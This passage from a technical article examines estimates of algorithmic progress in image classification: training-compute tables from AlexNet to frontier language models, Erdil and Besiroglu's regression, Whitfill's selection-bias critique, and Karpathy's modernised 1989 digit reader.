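| ResNet-50 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10 minutes |
| GoogLeNet | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 minutes |
| MobileNet v1 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2 minutes |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 54 seconds |
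| EfficientNet-b0 | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 30 seconds |

The AlexNet training run that takes 22 minutes here originally took five to six days. One such chip could repeat all fifteen of Hernandez and Brown's own runs, each continued for the full 90 epochs, in about 19 hours.

40% of peak speed is optimistic for networks this small. To finish training in 30 seconds, EfficientNet-b0 would have to process 170,000 images a second, and reading and decoding them would probably take longer than the arithmetic. At 10% of peak speed, training would take an hour and a half for AlexNet and two minutes for EfficientNet-b0.

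### Later and larger runs

In 2020, Google researchers used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train ViT-H/14, a vision transformer, on a private collection of 300 million images. That is about 7,500 times AlexNet's training budget and more than 300,000 times EfficientNet-b0's.

A year later, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained vision transformers on up to three billion images. The largest, with almost two billion parameters, reached 90.45% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. Their training budgets ranged from less than one to more than 10,000 core-days on the TPUv3, a Google chip with two cores. If a core has a peak speed of 6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second and runs at 40% of that, 10,000 core-days is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. At that rate, AlexNet's whole training run would have taken one core about six hours.

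Training budgets are higher for models that generate images and video. In a mid-2025 survey, Epoch AI found no image generator likely to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and listed a reported total of less than 10²³ for Stable Diffusion 3. It put Meta's video generator Movie Gen slightly below 10²⁵, and thought OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 were probably above 10²⁵, based on the quality of their videos and their developers' resources. Nobody scores these systems on ImageNet, so they show how large vision training runs have become but can't extend the efficiency record.

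The largest documented training runs are of language models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), a translated New York Times article, gives the highest figure for 2026, nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Training run | Year | FLOP | Multiple of AlexNet's budget | Time on the same chip |
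|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b0, to AlexNet's accuracy | 2019 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.02 | 30 seconds |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1 | 22 minutes |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 34 | 12.5 hours |
| ViT-H/14 | 2020 | 4 × 10²¹ | 7,500 | 4 months |
| Vision transformer, 10,000 core-days | 2021 | about 2 × 10²² | 40,000 | 1.6 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 40 million | 1,700 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 900 million | 40,000 years |
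| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | 1.9 billion | 79,000 years |

Not every leading model is at the bottom of this table. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that this figure includes the reinforcement learning after pre-training, and a reply there notes that "most" leaves room for a few larger models. Even a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses almost 200 million times as much compute as AlexNet's. The gap is also growing, because training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

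### When compute was scarce

AlexNet was too big for one GTX 580, a gaming card with 3 GB of memory, so its designers split it across two. This was normal equipment for the time. According to OpenAI, most of the notable results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics cards and between about 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Between 2014 and 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 faster cards, and their totals rose to between 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP. They usually split each batch of images across the cards. Each extra card soon helped less, so larger runs had limited value even for those who could pay for them. Much larger batches and special-purpose chips such as Google's TPUs eased this limit in 2016 and 2017.

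The compute used to train classifiers on ImageNet alone grew much more slowly than that of the largest AI training runs. OpenAI counts 8.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a large VGG network of 2014, which took four GPUs about 15 days to train, and 10¹⁹ for the large ResNet a year later. By the end of 2017, the largest AI run used more than ten thousand times as much compute as either. Xception, a Google network, used about 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP on 60 GPUs over a month, but that run trained on a private collection of hundreds of millions of photographs.

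Some of the extra compute went into more training runs instead of bigger ones. Google's Neural Architecture Search project used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 4,000 times AlexNet's total, but divided it among 12,800 networks, each trained for 50 epochs on 50,000 small images. Each network used about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a third of what AlexNet had used years before.

### When data were scarce

A fixed set of 1.28 million photographs limits how much extra compute can help. The compute can go into more epochs, but AlexNet's last 28 added almost nothing. It can also go into a larger network, which helps until the network has learned about as much as it can from the photographs and starts to memorise them.

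When compute is too scarce to process all the available photographs, the best method is the one that learns most per operation. With enough compute for many passes over the same photographs, data becomes the limit, and the best method is the one that learns most from each photograph, even if that takes much more arithmetic.

Zhai and colleagues could tell the two apart because they varied network size, number of images and length of training separately. They measured each network's ImageNet error after fitting a simple classifier to ten labelled examples per class. A large vision transformer, ViT-L/16, stalled at 27% error when it had 30 million images to learn from, however long it trained. With larger collections it reached 19%. Their smallest network, Ti/16, did equally well on every collection because it was limited by its own size. Although Ti/16 uses less compute per image, it had to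 see nearly 100 times as many images as ViT-L/16 to match its error.

ViT-L/16 stalled on a collection of 30 million images. A 2012 convolutional network has a different architecture, so the same figure may not apply to it. But ImageNet-1k is more than twenty times smaller than that collection, so large training runs on it seem likely to have hit a similar limit.

The 44-fold gain mostly applies to training with little compute. Most of the newer networks pass 79.1% accuracy long before they have learned all they can from the photographs. Hernandez and Brown label the saving in epochs "data efficiency", although the newer networks only made fewer passes over the same 1.28 million photographs. The comparison does not show how well the methods of 2012 and 2019 would use a hundred times more photographs.

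### The step from small runs to large ones

Hernandez and Brown nevertheless applied ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain to the largest runs of the day. They multiplied it by the 300,000-fold growth in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, to get a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute.

OpenAI's total for AlexNet multiplied by 300,000 is 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Multiplying that by 25 implies that matching the largest systems of 2018 with the methods of 2012 would have taken 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat more than the 2.6 × 10²⁴ that Bhatia gives for GPT-3.5. The evidence for the factor of 25 is a ShuffleNet run of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the runs it is used to adjust are over six million times larger.

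The product is right if the efficiency gain doesn't depend on scale and is about the same in Go or translation as in image classification. Otherwise, it is right only if the factor of 25 leaves out enough progress to offset any shrinkage in the gain at larger budgets.

Hernandez and Brown rely mainly on the second. They restrict the claim to training runs near the peak size of 2018, so the 300,000 applies by definition. They first considered defining effective compute by what an elite team of 2012 could have done with a great deal of hardware, but nobody can observe that. They argue that 25 is more likely too low than too high. Translation had improved faster than image classification, and a further threefold gain over five years would be enough for Go to outpace it too. They also point again to the unmeasured savings from new capabilities, which they think could be a factor of 100 or more.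 They concede that nobody knows how typical ImageNet is, but judge this uncertainty smaller than the unmeasured savings.

The training budgets in these comparisons matter as much as the efficiency gains. The figures for Go are approximate and start from the 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP above.

| Comparison | Older method's compute (FLOP) | Newer method's compute (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and ShuffleNet v2, images | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 25 |
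| Seq2Seq and Transformer, translation | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 61 |
| GNMT and Transformer, translation | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 9 |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, Go | 1.4 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²² | 8 |

The Transformer's 61-fold gain comes from a run barely larger than AlexNet's, so it is weak evidence about runs of 10²³ FLOP. The figure is also uncertain. OpenAI's worked example for Seq2Seq gives 7.3 to 8.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a fifth of the total in the table, probably because the table counts an ensemble of five networks. Compared with a single network, the gain would be 11- or 12-fold, although a single network also translates less well. GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, is a better baseline, and the Transformer achieved a ninefold gain over it within a year. Only the Go comparison involves runs of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. It suggests that large efficiency gains were possible at that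 scale, but it covers only one year's work by one group and starts after 2012.

So the estimate depends heavily on the unmeasured savings from new capabilities. In the earlier example of a shrinking gain, the factor of 25 fell to 1.07 over a 300,000-fold increase in compute. The omitted savings would have to be at least 23-fold to restore the original factor. Hernandez and Brown's guess of 100-fold or more is well above that, and it is quite believable for a task like Go, since enlarging a 2012 image classifier would not produce a strong player. But the argument would then no longer depend on the factor of 25 or on ImageNet.

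Data also complicate scaling up, which by definition includes any extra data the bigger network needs. If an AlexNet-style network had 300,000 times the compute, with the increase split evenly between operations per image and number of images, it would need about 550 times as many photographs for the same 90 epochs. That is 700 million photographs, or fifty times the full ImageNet collection. Game-playing programs don't have this problem because they generate their own training games, which is one more reason to doubt that a factor from ImageNet applies to them.

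Most of the 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute comes from the 300,000-fold growth in training compute, which doesn't depend on the size of the algorithmic gain. With a gain anywhere between 1.07 and 310, the two extremes in the earlier example, effective compute still grew between 320,000-fold and 93-million-fold. Hernandez and Brown split the 300,000 into hardware progress at the pace of Moore's law, which gives a factor of about 8 over six years, and greater spending and parallelism, which must then account for the remaining factor of 37,500. Algorithms may well have contributed more than better chips did, but on these figures both contributed far less than spending and parallelism.

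Researchers still multiply compute by a single efficiency factor, partly because one that varies with scale is much harder to model. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, does this and lists among its limitations that the approach "fails to capture how improvements may vary across different scales". In 2020, Hernandez and Brown suggested addressing the problem by fitting scaling curves to the older methods and extrapolating them to budgets at which nobody would pay to train an outdated network.

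## The statistical estimate: compute needs halving every nine months

Erdil and Besiroglu collected the accuracies that researchers had published for their own models, estimated how much compute each model had taken, and fitted one equation to all of them, without retraining any networks. Their data cover far larger training runs than Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study, including vision transformers trained on hundreds of millions of photographs, but the training recipe was not held constant across models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, compared with 16 months in the earlier study.

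The numbers below come from the August 2023 version of the paper. A summary from the previous December, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), gave the same halving time of nine months and the same interval of 4 to 25 months.

### The published models

The dataset has 124 models, according to the paper, all tested on ImageNet-1k. It extends one that Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues compiled for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) to show how strongly progress depends on computing power. Most papers don't report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from either the operation count or the hardware, the two methods OpenAI used for AlexNet. When they couldn't work out what share of peak speed the chips reached, they often assumed 30%.

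They kept at most three models from any one paper. They left out re-implementations because they found the reported accuracies unreliable and because a later copy of an old network may benefit from newer software. They also left out networks found by architecture search, which they expect to scale differently. These two exclusions remove every run behind the 44-fold gain, although the dataset includes the original versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50.

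### Accuracy as a product

The equation treats top-1 accuracy, P, as the product of a compute term and a data term:

$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With the fitted coefficients, C and D are

$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,t + 0.154 \ln\frac{\text{compute}}{4.7 \times 10^{17}}$$

$$D = 1.783 + 0.019\,t + 0.063 \ln\frac{\text{images}}{1.28 \times 10^{6}}$$

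where t is the number of years since 2012. The divisors are AlexNet's compute and number of training images, so for AlexNet itself everything after the first number is zero. Its compute term is σ(0.889) = 0.709, its data term is σ(1.783) = 0.856, and the product is 60.7%. AlexNet's published accuracy is about 63%.

Because the two terms multiply, plenty of one input cannot make up for a shortage of the other. With unlimited compute, the first term goes to 1 and accuracy equals the second. For a network trained on ImageNet-1k alone, that limit is 85.6% in 2012 and 87.8% in 2022. When both terms are close to 1, the error is roughly the sum of two power laws, one in compute with an exponent of 0.154 and one in data with an exponent of 0.063. Halving the compute part of the error then takes 90 times the compute, and halving the data part takes 60,000 times as many photographs.

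| Coefficient | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compute term, starting value | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| Compute term, per year | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| Compute term, per unit of log compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| Data term, starting value | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| Data term, per year | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| Data term, per unit of log data | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, or refitting the equation to random resamples of the dataset, here 100 of them. They are labelled 95% in the paper's table but 90% in its text. The fit is somewhat fragile, because quite different sets of coefficients can fit the data almost equally well, and in 2% to 5% of resamples the fit switches to one of these alternatives. To keep the data coefficients realistic, Erdil and Besiroglu had to add priors that pull the estimates towards zero.

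The published accuracies also scatter around the curve. If the −2.16 in the paper is the logarithm of the noise's standard deviation, the standard deviation is about 0.115 in log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P). At 80% accuracy, that is nearly two percentage points, while a year of algorithmic progress adds about 1.2 points. Two models from the same year with the same compute and data can therefore easily differ by as much as a year and a half of progress.

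### From the coefficients to a halving time

Each year adds 0.159 to C. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Dividing the second number by the first gives the halving time:

$$\ln 2 \times \frac{0.154}{0.159} = 0.67 \text{ years} = 8.1 \text{ months}$$

The published halving time of 8.95 months is the average over the bootstrap resamples, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. The average is higher than 8.1 months because a few resamples have a very small yearly coefficient, which gives a very long halving time, and none are equally extreme on the short side. If the interval also comes from 100 resamples, each end depends on two or three of them.

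The paper also puts the growth of effective compute at 101% a year. This is a logarithmic rate, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.01, or about 2.7, each year rather than doubling. The same kind of rate for effective data is 38% a year, with an interval from −47% to 134%. Because that interval includes zero, the dataset can't show whether newer algorithms make better use of a given set of photographs.

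Over the seven years that the 2020 study covered, these halving times give very different gains.

| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55 months (lower end) | 10.4 | 13 million |
| 8.06 months (from the printed coefficients) | 2.8 | 1,400 |
| 8.95 months (bootstrap average) | 2.5 | 670 |
| 15.4 months (the 44-fold gain) | 1.7 | 44 |
| 25.4 months (upper end) | 1.4 | 10 |

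The 44-fold gain lies within the interval, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. But the interval runs from 10-fold to 13-million-fold, wide enough to contain almost any proposed estimate. The printed coefficients and the bootstrap average give halving times less than a month apart, yet that difference changes the seven-year gain by a factor of two.

Thompson and colleagues had already found a similar rate with a simpler regression. Computing power alone explained 43% of the variance in ImageNet performance, and a time trend explained another 12%. Three years of the trend improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in computing power, which implies a halving time of 10.8 months. This is only modest support for the nine-month estimate, since the later dataset grew out of the earlier one. The earlier regression also used the operations in a single pass through the network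 rather than training compute. Thompson and colleagues add that algorithmic improvements may themselves require more computing power, in which case the time trend isn't separate from compute.

### Harder thresholds and shorter halving times

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their halving time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy threshold. They used their fitted equation to calculate the halving time at five thresholds and found that it falls from 7.72 months at 60% accuracy to 0.67 months at 88%.

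The equation shows where this comes from. Write S for the accuracy ceiling that the data term sets, σ(D), and hold the number of photographs fixed. The halving time at threshold P is then

$$T = \frac{0.154 \, \ln 2}{0.159 + 0.019 \, \dfrac{S(1-S)}{S-P}}$$

The first part of the denominator is the yearly improvement in how efficiently networks use compute. The second part accounts for the ceiling also rising slightly each year. This rise matters little when the threshold is far below the ceiling, but a network needs an enormous amount of compute to reach a threshold just below it, and a slightly higher ceiling removes most of that need.

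With ImageNet-1k's 1.28 million photographs and the year 2017, when the ceiling is 86.7%, the formula reproduces four of the five published values.

| Top-1 threshold | Published halving time (months) | Formula, for 2017 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 | out of reach |

The 2017 ceiling is below 88%, so no amount of compute would have been enough to reach that accuracy that year. With these coefficients, the ceiling for 1.28 million photographs does not pass 88% until 2023. The formula gives the published halving time of 0.67 months when the ceiling is about 0.1 percentage points above the threshold. With 300 million photographs in 2020, the ceiling would be 90.7%, and the halving time at 88% would be an unremarkable 5.9 months.

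All of this variation depends on the yearly coefficient of the data term, 0.019, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the coefficient is zero, the halving time is 8.1 months at every threshold. If it is negative, which is within the interval, halving times get longer as thresholds get harder. The general point about thresholds still holds, but the 0.67 months isn't evidence that anyone improved high-accuracy training that fast.

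The accuracy threshold can't explain the gap between nine months and 16 either. The fitted equation gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, which is close to AlexNet's level, and no more than about eight months even at the lowest possible threshold. If the equation is right, Hernandez and Brown, who used AlexNet's accuracy as their threshold, should have found a halving time of about eight months, but they found 16.

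The other explanation is that published results reflect better software libraries, whereas Hernandez and Brown ran old and new networks on the same software. But faster libraries don't change the number of operations, so they can affect this estimate only where compute was calculated from hardware and training time. If chips gradually ran closer to their peak speed while the assumed 30% stayed fixed, the compute totals for later models would be too low, and those models would look more efficient than they were. This error would appear in the fit as algorithmic progress.

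Chance may be enough to explain the difference, since 16 months is well within the interval. Random errors in the compute estimates would also shorten the estimated halving time, in two ways. They weaken the measured link between compute and accuracy, which lowers the 0.154, and because budgets grew over time, they shift part of the effect of compute into the yearly coefficient.

### Dividing the credit

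Erdil and Besiroglu also ask what share of each improvement in accuracy came from algorithms. The answer depends on the order in which one changes the inputs, because the same change raises accuracy less once accuracy is high. They therefore use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, which average each input's contribution over all possible orders.

Take a network from 2012 with AlexNet's compute and compare it with one from 2017 that has 100 times the compute and the same photographs. The fitted equation gives these accuracies:

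| | AlexNet's compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 algorithms | 60.7% | 71.2% |
| 2017 algorithms | 73.2% | 79.5% |

The total improvement is 18.8 points. Algorithms add 12.5 points if they change first and 8.3 if they change second, for an average of 10.4 points, or 55% of the total. Compute adds 10.5 points if it changes first and 6.3 if it changes second, for an average of 8.4 points, or 45%. When the amount of data changes as well, there are six orders to average instead of two.

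The next table shows results for some of the paper's pairs. ResNeXt-101 is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1k, BiT-L is a large ResNet that Google pre-trained on its private collection of 300 million photographs, and ViT-e is a very large vision transformer.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | no change |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | no change |
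| AlexNet | BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

The 2022 summary condenses this to roughly 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data. Within the algorithmic share, better use of compute explains 4 to 11 times as much as better use of data. Measuring the improvements in log-odds instead of percentage points barely changes the shares. (The error reductions that the paper prints beside them don't add up, though. It lists 24.0 points from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 and 6.6 from there to BiT-L, but only 24.2 for the whole distance. The first step should be about 17.6.)

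Algorithms account for 70.6% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 but only 24.9% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. Erdil and Besiroglu read this as a sign that algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones, and they suggest that better use of compute became relatively less important as compute budgets grew. Concluding that algorithms help most when compute is scarce, and that efficiency gains therefore shrink with scale, would go further than their reading.

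The shares can't support that conclusion, because they mostly reflect how much each input changed between the two models. Starting from AlexNet, the fitted equation gives algorithms a 71% share and compute 29% after five years and a tenfold increase in compute. For another three years, with 2,000 times the compute and 234 times as many photographs, it gives algorithms 25%, compute 48% and data 27%. The share for algorithms is smaller in the second step because they had less time to improve, while compute and data grew much more. Both results are within about two points of the published shares, but the compute multiples are round numbers that fit those shares, and the entries in the dataset may differ.

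Repeating the first step from where BiT-L ended, with the same five years and the same tenfold increase in compute, gives algorithms a share of 79%. The share should be lower here if scarce compute were the reason it was high in the first step, so in the fitted equation algorithms don't lose importance as budgets grow. Their share was low in the second step because a company spent far more on a single run and had far more photographs to train on. A different pair of models from the same years, both with academic budgets, would probably have given algorithms most of the credit again.

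### The same multiplier at every budget

In the formula for C, the calendar year and the logarithm of compute are simply added together. For the compute term, t years of better algorithms are therefore worth the same as multiplying compute by

$$e^{(0.159/0.154)\,t}$$

and the size of the budget does not appear in this expression. Seven years multiply a budget of 10¹⁷ FLOP by 1,400 and a budget of 10²³ FLOP by 1,400 as well. In effect, the scaling curves of all years are parallel. The slowly rising data ceiling is the only exception, and it matters only near the ceiling. So although the dataset spans a wide range of budgets, the estimate can't show whether efficiency gains are scale-independent. It assumes that they are. Epoch AI describes this as a general tendency of statistical estimates.

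Testing the assumption would take one more term, the product of the year and log compute. With c for compute as a multiple of AlexNet's, the formula would become

$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}\,t + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln c + \gamma\, t \ln c$$

The scaling exponent in year t is then α_compute + γt instead of a constant. The efficiency gain grows with the budget if γ is positive and shrinks with it if γ is negative. If γ is zero, the equation is the same as the original.

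Even a small γ would make the gain depend strongly on the budget. A γ of 0.005 a year would raise the exponent from 0.154 to 0.189 in seven years, making the gain 3.6 times larger at a budget a thousand times AlexNet's than at AlexNet's own. A γ of −0.005 a year would lower the exponent to 0.119, making the gain almost eight times smaller at the larger budget. The interval for the exponent runs from 0.075 to 0.229 even with γ fixed at zero, so a fit to a hundred-odd published models would be unlikely to distinguish these cases.

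The dataset also lacks the runs that would most help to estimate γ, those of old methods at large budgets and new methods at small ones. Researchers rarely publish either kind, and the ones they do publish are usually baselines in someone else's paper, which the ban on re-implementations excludes. Erdil and Besiroglu say their data are too sparse even to show whether progress was faster in some years than in others, which is an easier question.

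*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a later study by an overlapping team, did try changing exponents. It used the same general approach and compared about 20 versions of its equation by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. A version in which progress came only from changing exponents did hardly better than versions with no progress at all. In another version, which allowed both kinds of progress, the ordinary yearly improvement accounted for nearly all of it. The team concluded that the effect of changing exponents was negligible.

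That conclusion is weaker than it looks. In the printed formula, the exponent changes in proportion to the logarithm of the year. If this is the calendar year, its logarithm rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so with the fitted rates of 0.001 to 0.01, the exponents could not have changed noticeably, whatever the data. If the years instead run from 1 to 11, the logarithm rises by 2.4, and a rate of 0.01 would add 0.024 to an exponent. That would be a substantial change, since the fitted exponent for data is only about 0.04. Ho and colleagues also warn that new algorithms and larger runs usually arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

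This is a problem for any estimate that uses calendar time. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute behind notable AI models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Suppose researchers replace a method whose exponent is 0.20 with one whose exponent is 0.25, then make no further improvements. As their budgets grow, the new method's advantage over the old one rises by a factor of 4.1^0.25, or 1.4, every year. In a fit with a time trend and no interaction term, this can look like steady algorithmic progress.

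### When better algorithms change the budget

The equation also assumes that everyone in a given year has equally good algorithms, apart from random noise. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that estimates can be biased if algorithms differ in quality and laboratories choose the size of their runs after seeing how good their own are. The note is about Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models, but Whitfill thinks the problem affects almost all estimates from observational data.

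The simplest version of the argument has one input, the amount of training data D. Let L be the error, and let ε stand for how much better one laboratory's algorithms are than the average for that year. Then

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}\, t - \beta\,\varepsilon$$

where B is a constant. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β. Nobody can observe ε, so researchers fit the equation without it. This does no harm if ε is unrelated to the size of the run. But suppose the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data. Their large runs do well for two reasons, and the fit puts both into β. The estimate of β is then too high and that of β_year too low, so progress looks slower than it was. If the laboratories with the best algorithms use *less* data than their rivals, both errors reverse and progress looks faster than it was.

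Whitfill's theorem states this exactly. If data use grows over time, more data reduces error, and algorithms do improve, then the bias in the estimated rate has the opposite sign to the covariance between ln D and ε. The covariance must not be too negative, or the estimate of β itself would turn negative. Whitfill's formula for the bias can be rearranged into

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{r - g k}{1 + k}$$

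Here r is the true rate of progress and g is the yearly growth of the input, both on a logarithmic scale. The slope k relates algorithm quality to run size among laboratories in the same year. Because the numerator contains the product gk, a given amount of selection distorts the estimate more when budgets grow quickly.

To see how large the bias can get, Whitfill simulated results for the dataset sizes and years in the language study, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between ε and log data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill ran 1,000 simulations for each correlation but cautions against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

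Almost the same argument applies to vision, with compute in place of data. The next table inverts the formula to show what true halving time would produce an estimate of 8.95 months. The calculation leaves out the data term and assumes that compute grew 4.1-fold a year. Budgets for ImageNet models probably grew more slowly, which would make the bias smaller.

| Slope k | Algorithmic efficiency of a run with ten times its contemporaries' compute | True halving time (months) |
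|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.63 times theirs | 18 |
| −0.1 | 0.79 times theirs | 12 |
| 0 | the same | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 times theirs | 7 |
| 0.2 | 1.58 times theirs | 6 |

A mild negative relationship would be enough to bring the nine months into line with Hernandez and Brown's 16.

The relationship between training compute and algorithmic efficiency could be positive or negative. Whitfill's argument for a positive one is that the organisations with the most resources also tend to have the best engineers. In vision, Google had both. The relationship could be negative because a laboratory with much better algorithms can lead the field without an especially large run. Selective publication probably also makes it more negative. A network with a small training budget merits a paper only if it is unusually efficient, like the ones designed for phones, whereas a very large run can set an accuracy record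 with an ordinary design. The small runs in the dataset would therefore look better than typical small runs of their year. On balance, a negative relationship seems somewhat likelier for ImageNet, which would mean that nine months is too short, but nobody has measured it.

Controlled experiments offer a rough check because they keep the algorithm fixed while the size of the run changes. In language models, such experiments give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' observational estimate is about 0.04. If the whole difference were bias in β, progress would be overstated by about a factor of nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the results could differ for many other reasons. For selection alone to explain the difference, it would have to be extreme, with a k of −0.89, meaning that a laboratory with ten times as much data as its contemporaries had algorithms almost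 eight times worse.

The same check gives a less dramatic result for vision. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' experiments with a vision transformer allowed exponents from 0.24 to 0.40, compared with 0.154 here. Using those exponents in the halving-time formula, with the yearly coefficient unchanged, gives 13 to 21 months. But they measured a different quantity, the error after ten labelled examples per class, and their curves level off at a floor. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation has no such floor and reaches 100% accuracy with unlimited compute and data. Zhai and colleagues needed a floor above zero to describe their largest vision transformers. An equation without a floor must flatten in another way, such as through a lower exponent, so part of the gap between 0.154 and the experimental values may not come from selection.

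Anson Ho, co-lead author of the language study with Besiroglu, answered Whitfill in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Ho accepted that the assumption of equal algorithms across laboratories is "clearly false" and called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks several-fold yearly progress is plausible for language models, because different estimation methods all allow such rates. That is a fair point about the general range, but most of those methods also use observational data, so a bias they share would not make their estimates disagree.

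Whitfill suggests two remedies. One is to find something that changed laboratories' compute budgets without affecting the quality of their algorithms, such as an accidental chip shortage at some of them. The other is to run experiments in which the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets. These experiments can also supply the missing combinations: old networks with new training methods, and new networks at small budgets.

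## Newer training methods on older and small networks

### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters and trained for three days on a workstation, making 23 passes over 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. At about 64,000 multiply-adds per image, training took 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, about eight million times less than AlexNet's. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and tried to improve it with methods from the intervening 33 years.

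The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST, a later collection, to the same size. The rebuilt network misread 4.09% of 2,007 test digits, compared with 5.0% for the original network in 1989. Karpathy then made the following changes, keeping each one as he added the next.

| Change | Passes | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None (rebuilt 1989 network) | 23 | 4.09% |
| Modern measure of error during training | 23 | 4.38% |
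| AdamW, a newer rule for updating the parameters | 23 | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of each image by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and a simpler activation function | 80 | 1.59% |

The error fell by 61% with no extra data and no extra compute to run the finished network. Training took about 3.5 times as much compute because the number of passes rose from 23 to 80. Within the original 23 passes, the new methods removed only ten of 82 mistakes, which could easily be luck. Nearly all the improvement came with the image shifts and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both make it harder for the network to memorise its training images, and both need longer training to help. Karpathy found that extra passes with the old settings barely improved the result. The 1989 method may never reach an error of 1.59% on these images, in which case there is no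 finite efficiency gain at that threshold.

Karpathy also built a tiny vision transformer with roughly as many parameters and operations as the convolutional network, but could not get it to perform as well. He gives no error rate for it, so it's unclear how much worse it did. Karpathy thinks residual connections and batch normalization, two of the techniques that Hernandez and Brown credit for the 44-fold gain, matter only in much larger networks.

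More data helped both versions. With 50,000 digits and 100 passes, the old method reached 2.74% error and the new methods reached 1.25%. The new methods cut the error by 54% on this large set, compared with 61% on the small one, perhaps because extra data also makes memorising harder and leaves less for them to fix. The old method processed five million images to reach 2.74%, while the new methods reached 2.19% on the small set after 437,000. This suggests about an 11-fold efficiency gain, if the old method needed all 100 passes.

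### Three recipes for ResNet-50

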